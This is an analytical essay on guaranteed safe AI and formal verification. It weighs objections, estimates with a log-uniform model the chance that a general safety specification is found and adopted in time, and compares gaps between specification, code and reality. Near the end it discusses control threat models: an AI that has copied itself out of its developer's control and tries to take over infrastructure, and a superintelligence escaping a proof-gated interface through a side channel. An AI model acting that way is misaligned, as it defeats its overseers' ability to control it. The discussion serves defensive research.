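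His third limitation is missing data about the starting state, such as the condition of every cell in a body. Bounds on that state answer much of this objection. The tank proof requires only that the level start at or below 100, not the position of every water molecule. The objection still applies where safety depends on facts that nobody has measured. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Ammann's virus test would similarly require data on surface proteins and how they vary between people, which is much less than a map of the body but still a large scientific project.

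### Definitions that keep failing in cryptography

Wei Dai, who has worked on provable security in cryptography, worried that a team might prove a design safe and later discover that the proof or its definition of safety was wrong. He said that this still happens in cryptography after decades of work, and that safety is harder to define for an artificial general intelligence. He also doubted that there would be decades to correct the definitions. He noted that his experience in cryptography was more than ten years old.

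The history of encryption supports him. An early definition of security covered an eavesdropper who saw encrypted messages but could not interfere. Attackers then found that they could send altered messages to a server and learn from its error replies, so cryptographers adopted definitions that allowed for such attacks. Other attackers measured how long decryption took, which those definitions did not cover. These gaps appeared even though the goal, keeping a message secret, was fairly simple.

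Dai gave an example of why the goal for AI is less simple. Suppose an impregnable wall protects a person's property, but an AI system uses a convincing but wrong argument to persuade the owner to give up their goals. It is unclear whether the owner still has secure property rights. To define when an AI system has subverted someone, a researcher first has to define that person's goals and say which ways of changing them are legitimate.

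Omohundro agreed that such questions matter in the long run, but wanted to start with infrastructure that resists specified classes of attack. He suggested formalising mechanisms such as voting rules and prediction markets, so that people could be sure a system implemented them correctly. Dai thought this was more feasible but much less ambitious. He said it would not prevent an AI-designed bioweapon, so he did not see how Omohundro could present it as an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro replied that the modest projects were a first stage that later guarantees would depend on.

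Dai's argument gives a good reason to distrust the first general definition proposed. It doesn't rule out later improvement, since cryptographers kept most of what they had learned each time they strengthened a definition, and billions of people rely on the results. But the comparison with cryptography holds only if people survive their mistakes. A bank can replace a broken protocol, but a mistaken definition of safety could be much harder to correct if a powerful AI system had already acted on it.

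### What impossibility theorems rule out

Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and only some programs have it. For example, a plant controller could be built to run any program P, keeping a tank safe while P runs and flooding a street if P ever finishes. This controller is safe exactly when P runs forever. An algorithm that could decide whether any such controller is safe could therefore decide whether any given program runs forever, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

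Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular controller is safe, as the tank example shows. It also allows a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know". That is all guaranteed safe AI needs, because the verifier can reject any design that comes without a proof, although it will also reject some safe designs. More importantly for a general specification, the theorem is about checking programs against a property that someone has already defined, so it gives no reason to think that people can't define the property.

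Omohundro has made the opposite claim, that any safety property that holds has a formal proof, and he cites Gödel's completeness theorem. But that theorem covers only statements that are true in every situation the axioms allow. For example, a controller could search for a contradiction in the verifier's axioms and flood the street if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the street stays dry, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms can't prove that it will. Engineers can easily avoid building such a controller. The more practical difficulty is that a bridge may be safe because of facts about its steel that nobody has included in the axioms.

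Other theorems do concern what people want. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. This is a problem for a specification of everything humanity wants, but not necessarily for a limit on deaths, which people could agree on without ranking everything else. Arrow's result also doesn't cover rules that take into account how strongly people feel. The results on reward learning show that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's goals, but they don't rule out learning more by adding assumptions or asking questions.

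### Nonexistent, unknown or unnecessary

Nobody has shown that a useful general specification cannot exist. Dickson wrote about what people could achieve in the near term and Dai about how long definitions take to mature, and finding a specification in 2060 would refute neither claim. The sceptics have a strong case that no adequate one is known today, and advocates largely accept this. Ammann writes that guaranteed safe AI isn't meant to solve alignment in general and suits domains that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She also limits its aims to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles.

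The advocates' main claim is that a general specification is unnecessary. Ammann argues that people could cover a wide range of uses by producing many narrow specifications with the same tools. Her thesis for ARIA follows this plan by aiming for a common mathematical language in which experts can write specifications for their own fields. The claim is convincing where people can list the failures that matter and an AI system can act only through a channel that a verifier checks, as with a login server or a tank valve.

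Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains to argue that the work is feasible, but point to the dangers of AI in general to argue that it is important. He acknowledged that different people often make the two arguments. Still, the arguments together would justify the approach only if narrow specifications covered most of the danger. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work would allow proofs that an answer is correct and unique, and nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

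Systems that each meet a narrow specification can also cause harm together. Suppose two treatment plants on a river are each proven to release at most 30 units of water an hour, and the river floods above 50. If both release the maximum, the town downstream can flood even though both proofs are correct. An engineer can prevent this by writing a specification for the river. But an AI agent that can send email, hire people and buy equipment can combine services in ways that nobody has listed, and the advocates have not yet shown that narrow specifications are enough for such an agent.

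## How to put a probability and a date on a general specification

A funder who can't know whether a general specification exists still has to estimate the chance of getting one in time, and this is easier in three steps:

1. A usable specification exists.
2. Someone finds it by a given date, if it exists.
3. The people who deploy powerful AI adopt it in time, if someone finds it.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives the overall chance, as long as each later one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

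A usable specification has to leave an AI system free to do useful work and be short enough for people to audit. Without the limit on length, an endless list of harmful acts would count. The last of the six milestones, which is checked at the end of 2033, can serve as the test of whether someone has found a usable specification. Cryptographers' definitions often failed after publication, so the milestone's panel should give attackers a year to look for loopholes before it decides.

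There is little evidence for the first probability. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* is based on the belief that it will "eventually be possible" to build auditable models of everything physical and social that human flourishing depends on. It gives no date or probability for this, and a model is only part of what a specification needs. A 50% chance is a convenient placeholder, but someone who shares Wei Dai's doubts might choose 10%.

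### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The second probability depends on how much work the search will take, which nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote about such problems for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and one of his examples was writing down a concrete description of our values. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, which is the total effort needed to solve it. People who don't know the order of magnitude of the difficulty should give roughly the same probability to every doubling of effort. Going from 100 to 200 person-years is then as likely to solve the problem as going from 1,000 to 2,000. This is called a log-uniform distribution.

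Let x be the effort spent so far without success, z the most effort the problem could plausibly need, and y the total effort by the date of the forecast. Then, for a problem that has a solution,

chance of success by y = ln(y/x) / ln(z/x)

(Cotton-Barratt uses the same letters in a different order.)

Suppose total effort by the end of 2033 (y) is four times today's (x), and z is 1,000 times x. A factor of four is two doublings and a factor of 1,000 is about ten, so the chance is 2/10, or 20%. If AI labour makes y ten times larger, y/x is 40, or about 5.3 doublings, and the chance is 53%. Multiplying by a 50% chance that a specification exists gives 10% and 27%. Multiplying again by a 40% chance of adoption in time gives 4% and 11%.

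The factor of 40 is slightly too high, because AI can't speed up work that people have already done. If only the new work grows tenfold, y/x is 31 and the probability falls from 53% to 50%.

In a sequel, Cotton-Barratt uses the same formula to show that if total effort grows at a steady rate, every year adds the same chance of success until effort reaches the upper limit. Quadrupling in seven years requires growth of about 22% a year. If a specification exists, the chance that someone has found it reaches 50% by 2044 and 100% by about 2061. But a forecaster who thinks there is only a 50% chance that one exists should not quote 2044 as a median date, because the overall chance of success doesn't reach 50% until about 2061.

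The assumption of equal chances for every doubling is crude. Cotton-Barratt's test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty has more than about a 30% chance. A limit of 1,000 narrowly fails this test because it gives each tenfold range 33%. He also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. A reader of the forum version of his essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, doubted that problems follow such a curve and asked for a set of solved problems that did. Using a Pareto curve that starts with the same chance per unit of effort makes only a modest difference here, giving 18% and 41% instead of 20% and 53%.

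Whether success is plausible yet matters more. The formula allows for a solution tomorrow, which few people who have read the current candidates would expect. If success requires at least twice the effort so far, the range starts at 2x and the 20% falls to 11%. The 53% falls only to 48%, because a fortyfold increase goes far beyond 2x.

### Which input moves the answer most

The central case in this table assumes a 50% chance that a general specification exists, four times today's effort by 2033, an upper limit on the effort required of 1,000 times today's, and a 40% chance of adoption. Together these give a probability of 4%. Each row changes one input.

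| Input | Pessimistic value | Result | Optimistic value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a specification exists | 10% | 0.8% | 90% | 7.2% |
| Total effort by 2033 | 2 times today's | 2.0% | 40 times today's | 10.7% |
| Upper limit of difficulty | 1,000,000 times today's effort | 2.0% | 100 times today's effort | 6.0% |
| Chance of adoption in time | 10% | 1.0% | 90% | 9.0% |

Existence and adoption each change the result ninefold because the formula multiplies by them. The logarithm reduces the effect of the other two inputs, so changing the upper limit by a factor of 10,000 changes the result only threefold. Cotton-Barratt likewise concludes that uncertainty about the upper limit rarely changes an estimate by much more than a factor of ten, unless the problem is impossible or still out of reach. The optimistic value for effort adds the most percentage points, but only because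 it assumes a very large gain from AI.

Forecasters who spend a week refining the upper limit are therefore probably working on the wrong input. They would learn more by asking what would convince them that no usable specification exists, or which companies would accept a specification that made their product less useful.

### Ways to get the wrong answer

A common mistake is to estimate each step separately and multiply the results. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that harm is a simple concept and that it is a messy one. If it is simple, the three probabilities are 90%, 50% and 70%. If it is messy, they are 10%, 10% and 30%. The averages are 50%, 30% and 50%, which multiply to 7.5%. The correct answer is 16%, which comes from multiplying within each case and then averaging the two products. It is higher because the steps tend to succeed together. If someone has found a specification,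 harm is probably simple, and adoption is then more likely than it first looked.

Failure also changes the estimate for more than one step. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a researcher who can't tell whether a failure means that the approach was bad or that the whole problem is hard. A failed search for a specification could also mean that none exists. A forecaster who starts with a 50% chance that one exists should lower it to 44% if effort quadruples by 2033 without success, and to 32% after a fortyfold increase without success.

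Long chains are also very sensitive to small changes in judgement. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* describes an estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe that began by multiplying the probabilities of eleven claims to get about 37.5%. That requires an average probability of about 91% per claim, and lowering each by five points would reduce the product to about 20%. The writer thought 37.5% was too high and cut it to 3.38% to allow for biases and factors outside the model, then raised it to 17.42% a year later. A three-step chain is less sensitive to small changes, but a final adjustment can still affect the result more than all the arithmetic before it.

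Another error is to apply AI's gains in proof work to the search for a specification. The formula needs the effort spent on that search, and most of the measured gains from AI are in proofs. One commenter on *Why theorems* thought that formulating the right theorem was probably harder than proving it, since nobody yet knew what kind of theorem to prove. In *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety*, a contributor considers writing specifications solvable for software but puts formalising psychology at the opposite end of the scale. Suppose AI makes proof work ten times as productive but only doubles the output of people working on definitions of harm. Total effort on the specification then reaches eight times today's level, and the chance that a specification exists and someone finds it by 2033 is 15%. Using the tenfold gain by mistake would raise those figures to 40 times and 27%.

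Because nobody can check the upper limit, a forecaster can easily choose one to suit a conclusion. If effort quadruples, the chance of success is 50% with a limit of 16 times today's effort, but 10% with a limit of a million times. *How hard a problem is alignment* offers a more disciplined starting point by comparing person-years with past projects. It suggests that AI safety is harder than steam engines but probably easier than the Apollo programme, and guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done. That guess covers alignment in general, not formal specifications, but it shows how much a forecast depends on interpretation. If a forecaster takes ten times today's effort as the upper limit, quadrupling effort gives a 60% chance of success. Taken literally, the guess means that the work needs five to ten times today's effort, so quadrupling effort has no chance of success.

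The choice of x can matter even more. Suppose researchers have spent 500 person-years trying to define safe behaviour formally and will spend another 1,500 by 2033, quadrupling the total as in the example. Someone who also counts 50,000 person-years of moral philosophy and law would say that effort will grow by only 3%. If z is still 1,000 times x, the chance of success falls from 20% to 0.4%. The narrower count is easier to defend because most philosophers weren't trying to write something a verifier could use, but they did explore many of the ideas a specification would draw on. Forecasters should write down what they count as effort, and choose the upper limit, before they calculate anything. They should also show the result for at least one other upper limit.

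### What forecasters have published

Few people have published probabilities for formal safety agendas, and the nearest ones don't address a general specification. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, *Conditional on safe AGI being developed, will there be significant mathematical results* stood at 24% in April 2025. That figure applies only if people succeed in building safe artificial general intelligence, a term the market's creator declined to define. The creator also said that partial results would be enough if AI safety were as well understood as P versus NP, where most experts are confident of an answer that nobody has proved. A "yes" therefore wouldn't require a specification.

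In September 2025, the prediction market *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?* stood at 26%. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to formalise arguments that are persuasive without being proofs. The market combines the question of whether the mathematics is tractable with the question of whether success would matter for safety. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside assessment by a mathematician, treats these separately. Very few people traded in the market, so one confident trader could have set the price.

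More people have answered broader questions. In June 2026, 218 forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave a 1% chance that OpenAI would announce by the end of June 2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. This forecast is almost no help in predicting formal work, since a company could make the announcement without a theorem, or have a good theorem and announce nothing. Another question on the site asks what percentage of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider the techniques of the time sufficient. The estimate fell from 40.6% in Metaculus' figures for September 2025 to 19.8% nine months later. This is the expected share of experts, not the probability that alignment will succeed. The experts might all be wrong, and they might be satisfied with techniques that involve no proofs.

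The prediction market closest to the adoption question is *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities?*, which stood at 35% in October 2025. It settles a year after artificial general intelligence arrives, and its creator plans to judge the result mainly by asking three leading AI systems. A consensus at that point could come too late for the first powerful systems.

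Researchers have been more willing to give dates. In 2022 David Dalrymple, who ran ARIA's programme before Ammann, predicted that his original plan for using powerful AI safely would take five to ten years. In July 2026 he recalled on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Alignment with Awakening*) that Connor Leahy, another AI safety researcher, had expected it to take 30 to 60 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of about six in time, but by far more in effort. If total effort grows by 22% a year, Dalrymple's dates imply that the plan needed three to seven times the effort spent by 2022, while Leahy's imply roughly 400 to 140,000 times.

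Dalrymple also estimates that 5% to 12% of GDP comes from tasks for which someone could write a specification with exactly one solution. A usable specification is much more likely to exist for those tasks than for an agent that can do anything, so a forecast about them needs its own chain of probabilities. He acknowledged that restricting AI to such tasks would give up most of what it could do.

### Advanced AI as a deadline

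Dalrymple's forecast of 2027 to 2032 may still come true. He said in July that the work was on schedule to produce useful tools by the end of 2027. His estimate of how long the work will take has hardly changed, but he now considers that range too late for the original purpose, because a method for keeping dangerous superintelligence from being deployed would already have to be ready.

ARIA's spending changed for the same reason. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because he expected general models to acquire many of the same abilities. According to Ammann, the programme moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It then turned to computer security, where results come faster and Ammann's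 team is now spending £22 million on eight projects.

Faster AI therefore adds labour to the search but leaves less time for it. The table shows the chance that a specification exists and someone finds it by the end of a given year, assuming a 50% chance that one exists and an upper limit of 1,000 times today's effort. The 69% column uses the growth rate at which effort increases fortyfold in seven years.

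| Deadline | Effort grows 22% a year | Effort grows 69% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 4% | 11% |
| 2033 | 10% | 27% |
| 2045 | 27% | 50% |

With growth at 22% a year, twelve more years have the same effect as a tenfold gain from AI labour by 2033. A forecaster who expects AI to speed up research greatly should usually also expect powerful AI early, and so use the top right of the table. Someone who expects slow progress should use the bottom left. Combining the labour from the fast scenario with the deadline from the slow one gives 50%, the highest figure possible with these inputs, but that combination is unlikely.

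Adoption also takes time. If companies need four years to build a specification into their products, one that has to be in use by the end of 2033 must be ready by the end of 2029, and the probability falls from 10% to 4%. *My AI Opinions* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a reason to expect this delay to be a serious constraint. It predicts that superhuman AI will arrive before AI of roughly human ability has finished spreading through the economy, because in many fields AI went from the level of a child to that of an expert within a few years, and the step from expert to better than any human is smaller. A specification that researchers found with the help of human-level AI might then have to spread even faster than that AI did. Shortages of computing power, among other things, could lengthen the time between human-level and superhuman AI.

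Politics may be a bigger obstacle than the time companies need. Under the original plan, governments and companies would agree to deploy powerful AI only through a verified gatekeeper. Ammann now considers a timely agreement less likely. Dalrymple still thinks the method is technically feasible, but he gave up on coordination, largely because of reports that China was trying to make its own advanced chip-making machines, which would make a slowdown harder to enforce. A forecaster who accepts this should put adoption of his original plan near the bottom of its range, however promising the mathematics looks.

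A specification that misses the deadline could still be useful if the first powerful systems are mostly well behaved. Dalrymple expects them to be, and his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has fallen from over 70% in 2022 to less than 5%. He now wants formal tools so that trustworthy AI systems can prove things to one another and cooperate against rogue ones. He admits he can't pass on the evidence for his optimism, which comes largely from long conversations with the models. Someone who thinks the first powerful systems will probably be dangerous should give a late specification almost no value.

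Two funders can therefore agree on a 10% chance by 2033 and draw very different conclusions from it. If one expects powerful AI in 2030, much of that 10% covers specifications that would arrive too late to help, while a funder who expects it in 2050 has another 17 years after 2033 for the search. A forecast tied to a capability would be more useful to both. They could estimate the chance that the panel accepts a specification at least two years before an AI system can run a company without human help, and state separately when they expect such a system.

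## How to choose which gap to work on

Researchers can narrow many smaller gaps long before anyone finds a general specification, if anyone ever does. Most teams can work on only one or two of these gaps, so they need to know what closing each one would achieve.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds describes four levels between an intention and its result. Properties are things that should always or never be true. A specification describes what the system does, the implementation does it, and reality is the level people care about. At the treatment plant, one property is that the plant never floods anyone. The specification is that the water never rises above 100 centimetres, the implementation is the controller's code, and reality includes the valve, the pipes and the street.

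He thinks the gap between each level and the next is a serious difficulty for every kind of formal method. The table lists the gaps in his order, from properties to reality, and ends with two that affect every level.

| Gap | How it could cause trouble at the plant | What closing it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| From intended property to written specification | The specification limits the water level but allows the outflow to flood the street | Proofs that rule out the harms people care about |
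| From specification to implementation | The code opens the valve at 85 centimetres instead of 70 | Code without bugs in anything the specification covers |
| From small verified networks to large models | The controller is a neural network too large for any verifier | Proofs about the learned part of a system |
| From world model to reality | A storm adds 35 centimetres in one step | Guarantees that hold in the conditions the system meets |
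| From the proof to the machine actually running | The installed software differs from the version that engineers verified | Guarantees that a regulator or customer can rely on |
| Trust in the proof checker | A bug lets the checker accept a false proof | Less need to trust whoever wrote the proof |
| People's ability to audit large formal artefacts | Nobody has read all 500 pages of the specification | Confidence that the proof is about the right thing |

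A guarantee can fail at any of these gaps, so closing a small one achieves little while a large one stays open. Suppose there are five independent gaps, one with a 40% chance of containing a serious fault and the others with a 5% chance each. The chance of at least one fault is 51%. Closing one of the small gaps lowers it only to 49%, while closing the large one lowers it to 19%.

### Writing and auditing specifications

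A good specification protects against attacks that nobody has thought of. *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* argues that this holds for flexible systems, perhaps including powerful AI, whose future plans people could not foresee. For example, a proof that nobody logs in without valid credentials rules out every trick for doing so. But the protection covers only what people manage to write down. If the specification covers only who can log in, an attacker may still be able to crash the server and lock everyone out.

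Testers can sometimes do without a specification. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library with about a million users. Users write a property as a short test, and the library searches for inputs that break it. This connects properties directly to the implementation.

When researchers do write a full specification, someone has to read it. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a proof because colleagues read and discuss it, and that nobody would do this for long, tedious proofs about programs. Proof checkers can now verify such proofs automatically, which largely answers their objection. But their argument still applies to specifications, because only people can judge them.

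The 43 software projects in Vero have an average of 63 specifications each. At ten minutes per specification, a reviewer could read all of a project's specifications in about ten and a half hours, which is feasible. But the reviewer has to be almost perfect. Suppose 9% of the specifications are weaker than intended, the share that Bursuc and colleagues found in their sample of much smaller tasks, and the reviewer catches four out of five of the weak ones. If the errors are independent, the reviewer will miss at least one weak specification in about two-thirds of projects. Reducing this to one project in ten would require catching about 98% of them.

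Ammann wants auditing tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. At the plant, such a tool might display a run in which the tank stays at zero for a week, so that a reviewer can judge whether that is acceptable. The aim is for a small team to audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents. Nobody has shown that such tools can raise a reviewer's accuracy to 98%, but a team could test this with little effort by planting faults in specifications and counting how many the reviewers find.

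### From specification to implementation

Closing the gap between specification and code used to take most of the work, as it did for seL4, and this is where AI has helped most. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a single formal-methods specialist who directed many AI agents while a small trusted program checked every mathematical claim. It concludes that machine checking becomes essential to productivity at the speed of AI, because people could not otherwise use so much AI-written work. The paper covers one expert's project and does not claim that other researchers would get the same result. It is decent evidence that a specialist can now do work that once needed a team, but it provides little evidence about what an ordinary software company could do.

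*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, makes a more cautious case for the same work. AI agents might exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on, and people can't monitor everything the agents do. Using formal verification to protect even the parts that people can define formally leaves an agent fewer ways to attack, though it can't remove every weakness.

A proof about code covers only what the mathematical model of the code includes. Attackers exploit this through side channels, such as the time or electrical power a computer uses while handling a secret. A login server could follow its specification and still reveal a password to someone who measures its response times, unless the specification covers timing.

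*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* concludes that more advanced AI could remove many of the practical barriers to verification, but not all of them. Deployment will probably remain one. According to *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, many industries are slow to change their software even when they know it is vulnerable. Medical-device makers must deal with regulators, some firms fear lawsuits, and others can't tolerate downtime. Free proofs would not solve these problems, so a funder might do more good by paying a hospital supplier to install a verified component than by paying for another proof.

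### From small networks to large models

If the implementation is a neural network, nobody wrote its rules, so a verifier has to reason directly about its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, gives some idea of what the tools can handle. One of its long-standing benchmarks comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It has 45 networks, each with five inputs, 300 artificial neurons and about 13,000 parameters. One property to verify is that the network never advises that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

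Each neuron in these networks either passes on its input or outputs zero. A verifier that tried every combination would have to check up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Practical tools instead calculate upper and lower bounds that hold for many cases at once, and split a group of cases only when the bounds are too loose to give an answer.

For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. Suppose a network gives the test image x the correct label, c. The verifier has to show that

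score of c at x′ > score of every other label at x′

for every image x′ in which each pixel differs from the same pixel of x by at most ε. VNN-COMP has included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, so the size of a network does not by itself decide whether tools can handle it. The size of ε matters too, because larger changes give looser bounds. Even a successful proof covers only images very close to x. A robustness proof for a photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover a photograph of the same sign in snow.

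Hatfield-Dodds said in 2024 that even a very small model, with a few billion parameters, was far larger than anything these tools could usefully verify. Someone might prove that a language model's probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but this would not help anyone decide whether to trust the model. A useful proof would cover a property people care about, such as never helping with a crime, but nobody can express that as a limit on how far each input may move.

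He also warned against proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as real numbers. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so a proof that x + 1 is always greater than x would not hold for the computer's arithmetic, even though it is correct for real numbers.

Translating a network between formats can also introduce errors. Engineers usually train a network in one program, then export it to another format for the verifier, which may interpret it differently from the computer that runs it. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by using a single definition of the network, written in Lean, for both running and verifying it. Its developers tried it on image classifiers, networks that approximate the equations of physics and a small neural controller. The system makes proofs about a network more trustworthy, but doesn't make large networks much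 easier to verify.

Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, thinks researchers should stop trying to verify large networks. His main evidence is 2024 work by Jason Gross and colleagues, who studied small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and used knowledge of how they work internally to shorten proofs about them. By Dougherty's account, the computation the proofs required still grew almost as fast as the cube of the model's width, even for a toy problem. At that rate, making a model 100 times as wide would multiply the computation by up to a million. He calls this approximately a negative result and considers the whole approach a nonstarter on the timescale that matters.

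Ammann is more hopeful about small neural controllers. Engineers could train a second network to act as a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, and then check it instead of searching for a conventional proof. The check still has to cover everything the controller might do, so this approach is more promising for a network that controls a valve than for a language model.

### From the world model to reality

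Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to show that the model matches a partly unknown world. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why. At the plant, the two activities overlap a lot. An engineer who writes down that inflow never exceeds 20 centimetres per step has also identified a threat, because anyone can now ask what happens in a storm. His advice is stronger for systems whose assumptions nobody could check, since a formal model would then add work but little knowledge.

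Measurements narrow this gap, but it may widen again when the plant gets a new pump or the climate changes.

### From the proof to the running machine

Even if the model is accurate, an outsider has to know that the proof is valid and that it describes the machine in use. The proof's validity is easier to establish. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* describes a personal project that proves that the formulas for training several common types of network layer are correct. The proofs depend on three axioms, and a separate program checks that they use no others. If two checkers each had a one in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their faults were independent, the chance that both accepted it would be one in a million. An AI system that deliberately searched for a fault might beat these odds, which is a good reason to attack checkers, as in the 2026 wager on a flawed Lean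 proof. Still, adding a second checker takes little effort compared with most other ways of reducing risk.

Dickson's fifth limitation is the difficulty of checking that a proof applies to a particular machine. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI had suggested that anyone would be able to audit a proof without trusting its maker. Dickson replied that the owner of a DNA synthesiser would struggle to know whether it matched the machine in the proof, because its circuits might contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. An inspector might have to take it apart and compare it with the full design, and giving inspectors that much access would create security risks. A chatbot's customers could not inspect the machine at all, because they use it over the internet. Dickson concluded that such guarantees would need intensive, continuous physical inspection, which AI companies would be unlikely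 to accept.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a proof could be enough by itself. Ammann acknowledges that a proof is useful only to the extent that people are willing to act on it, and that they need good reason to believe it applies to the system in question. She points to existing work on confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs and supply chain security.

These methods can help a great deal with software. In remote attestation, a standard technique in confidential computing, a chip calculates a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a secret key the manufacturer built in. A customer compares the signed fingerprint with that of the verified program. If they match, the customer still has to trust the chip and its manufacturer, but not the company running the service. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from an agreed program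 without revealing the program's private details, though generating the proof usually takes far more computing than producing the answer.

A fingerprint can't show that the controller's wire reaches the right valve, so Dickson is right that for physical systems someone has to inspect the equipment. This matters less where inspectors already visit, as they do at water plants and on aircraft. His objection is strongest against a company that offers the public a proof about a machine no outsider may examine.

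### Two places to start

ARIA and Dougherty have published different answers to the question of where to begin. Ammann's thesis for ARIA, from May 2026, organises the work on tools around four questions:

- Theory: what kinds of systems can people model formally?
- Infrastructure: how can people and AI agents store, search and analyse formal artefacts efficiently?
- Interaction: how can people and AI write and review those artefacts together?
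- Socio-technical integration: how can people make sure that the results are beneficial, trustworthy and governable?

The theory question mainly concerns world models. Ammann wants one mathematical language in which a plant's engineers could combine equations for water flow, a random process for storms and a neural network for the controller. Engineers already have a separate language for each, but a proof about the whole plant has to connect those languages.

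Work on infrastructure would help many AI agents write proofs about the same large system. Ammann imagines a database that accepts a new entry only with a valid proof. Two agents could work on separate copies, and if their changes conflicted, the database would identify the rule the combined version broke. This would mostly help close the gap between specification and implementation. The interaction work covers writing and auditing specifications, while the socio-technical question includes who decides on acceptable risks and whether a proof applies to the machine in use.

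Ammann also distinguishes scope from scale. Scope is the kind of system people can model and verify, such as a program, a physical process or something that contains a neural network. Adding random storms to the tank model would increase its scope. Scale is how close the verified work is to real use. It would increase if people verified the software of a whole plant and kept the proof up to date through five years of repairs. A funder should ask which of the two a proposal would advance, because a project can be impressive on one and make no progress on the other.

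ARIA's tools are meant to widen scope, but its first applications are in computer security, where the main challenge is scale. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of them, Keystone, as an attempt to build the software that serves language models to users, with machine-checked proofs of its key properties. Customers of such a service often share processors. A fault could let one customer see another's data, or let an attacker shut the service down for everyone. The proofs would make a company safer, even though they wouldn't show that the model gives safe answers.

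Dougherty argues for using formal methods to harden infrastructure, meaning the ordinary software around an AI system. A proof can ensure that a program matches its specification, which leaves an attacker only side channels and errors in the specification. This works best for pure functions, whose output depends only on their input. He expects a specification of human values to contain loopholes that a powerful optimiser would find, and he has a similar worry about mechanical engineering. He has also given up on verifying neural networks.

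That software includes login servers and the systems that control power grids. People want these to be secure anyway, but Dougherty argues that the prospect of superintelligent AI could justify spending far more on securing them than ordinary crime would. A well-defended grid might make it harder for an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control to take over. He also wants to verify the interface between an AI system and the world. In one scheme, the system may act only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification its human overseers have written.

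He does not claim any of this would be enough. He accepts that a superintelligence could probably escape such a box through a side channel, and he compares formal verification to a slice of Swiss cheese, which helps if the other slices have holes in different places. He is betting that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it can destroy humanity. He says Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between specifications and the world than rely fully on layers of defence.

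Other groups have reached similar conclusions about infrastructure. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published by the American policy research institute RAND, describes a design that could protect AI models from the most capable governments. It recommends dividing the system into strict partitions, linking them with hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, and formally verifying the protocols between partitions. Such a design depends much less on an accurate model of the outside world than a proof about a DNA synthesiser would.

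Dougherty's argument is persuasive for anyone who wants results within a few years, because specifications for infrastructure are comparatively clear and AI is already good at the proofs. It is a weaker reason for philanthropic funding, since governments and companies also want secure infrastructure. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) calls for expert meetings in cycles of four to six weeks to give operators practical guidance on using AI to assess their software. If governments respond, a small funder might add more by funding work they overlook, such as tools for auditing specifications.

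### A procedure for comparing gaps

A funder can compare gaps by estimating five things for each one, given a fixed budget and period:

1. Importance is how much harm closing the gap would prevent, on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Tractability is the chance that the funder's project would close it.
3. Neglect is the chance that nobody else's project would.
4. Resistance to AI is the chance that general progress in AI would leave the gap open without any special effort.
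5. Dependence starts at 1 and rises by 0.25 for each other gap that people can't close until they have closed this one.

The score is the product of the five numbers. Multiplying makes sense because a project achieves little if it has almost no chance of success, or if the gap would have closed anyway.

Experts can help with the first two estimates. In June 2026 Gopal Sarma, Rachel Steratore, Sunny Bhatt and Geoffrey Irving surveyed formal-methods practitioners on the importance and tractability of applications to AI safety. Practitioners are probably better judges of tractability than of importance, because they know which proofs are feasible but may know less about which AI failures would do the most harm. A funder could ask security researchers and AI developers about importance instead.

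How neglected a gap is changes as funding programmes begin and end. By May 2026 ARIA had allocated all its money for tools but still had some for applications, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann lists maintenance, documentation and standards among the problems that will remain afterwards. A funder planning for 2028 might find that nobody is paying to maintain tools that several well-funded teams were building two years earlier.

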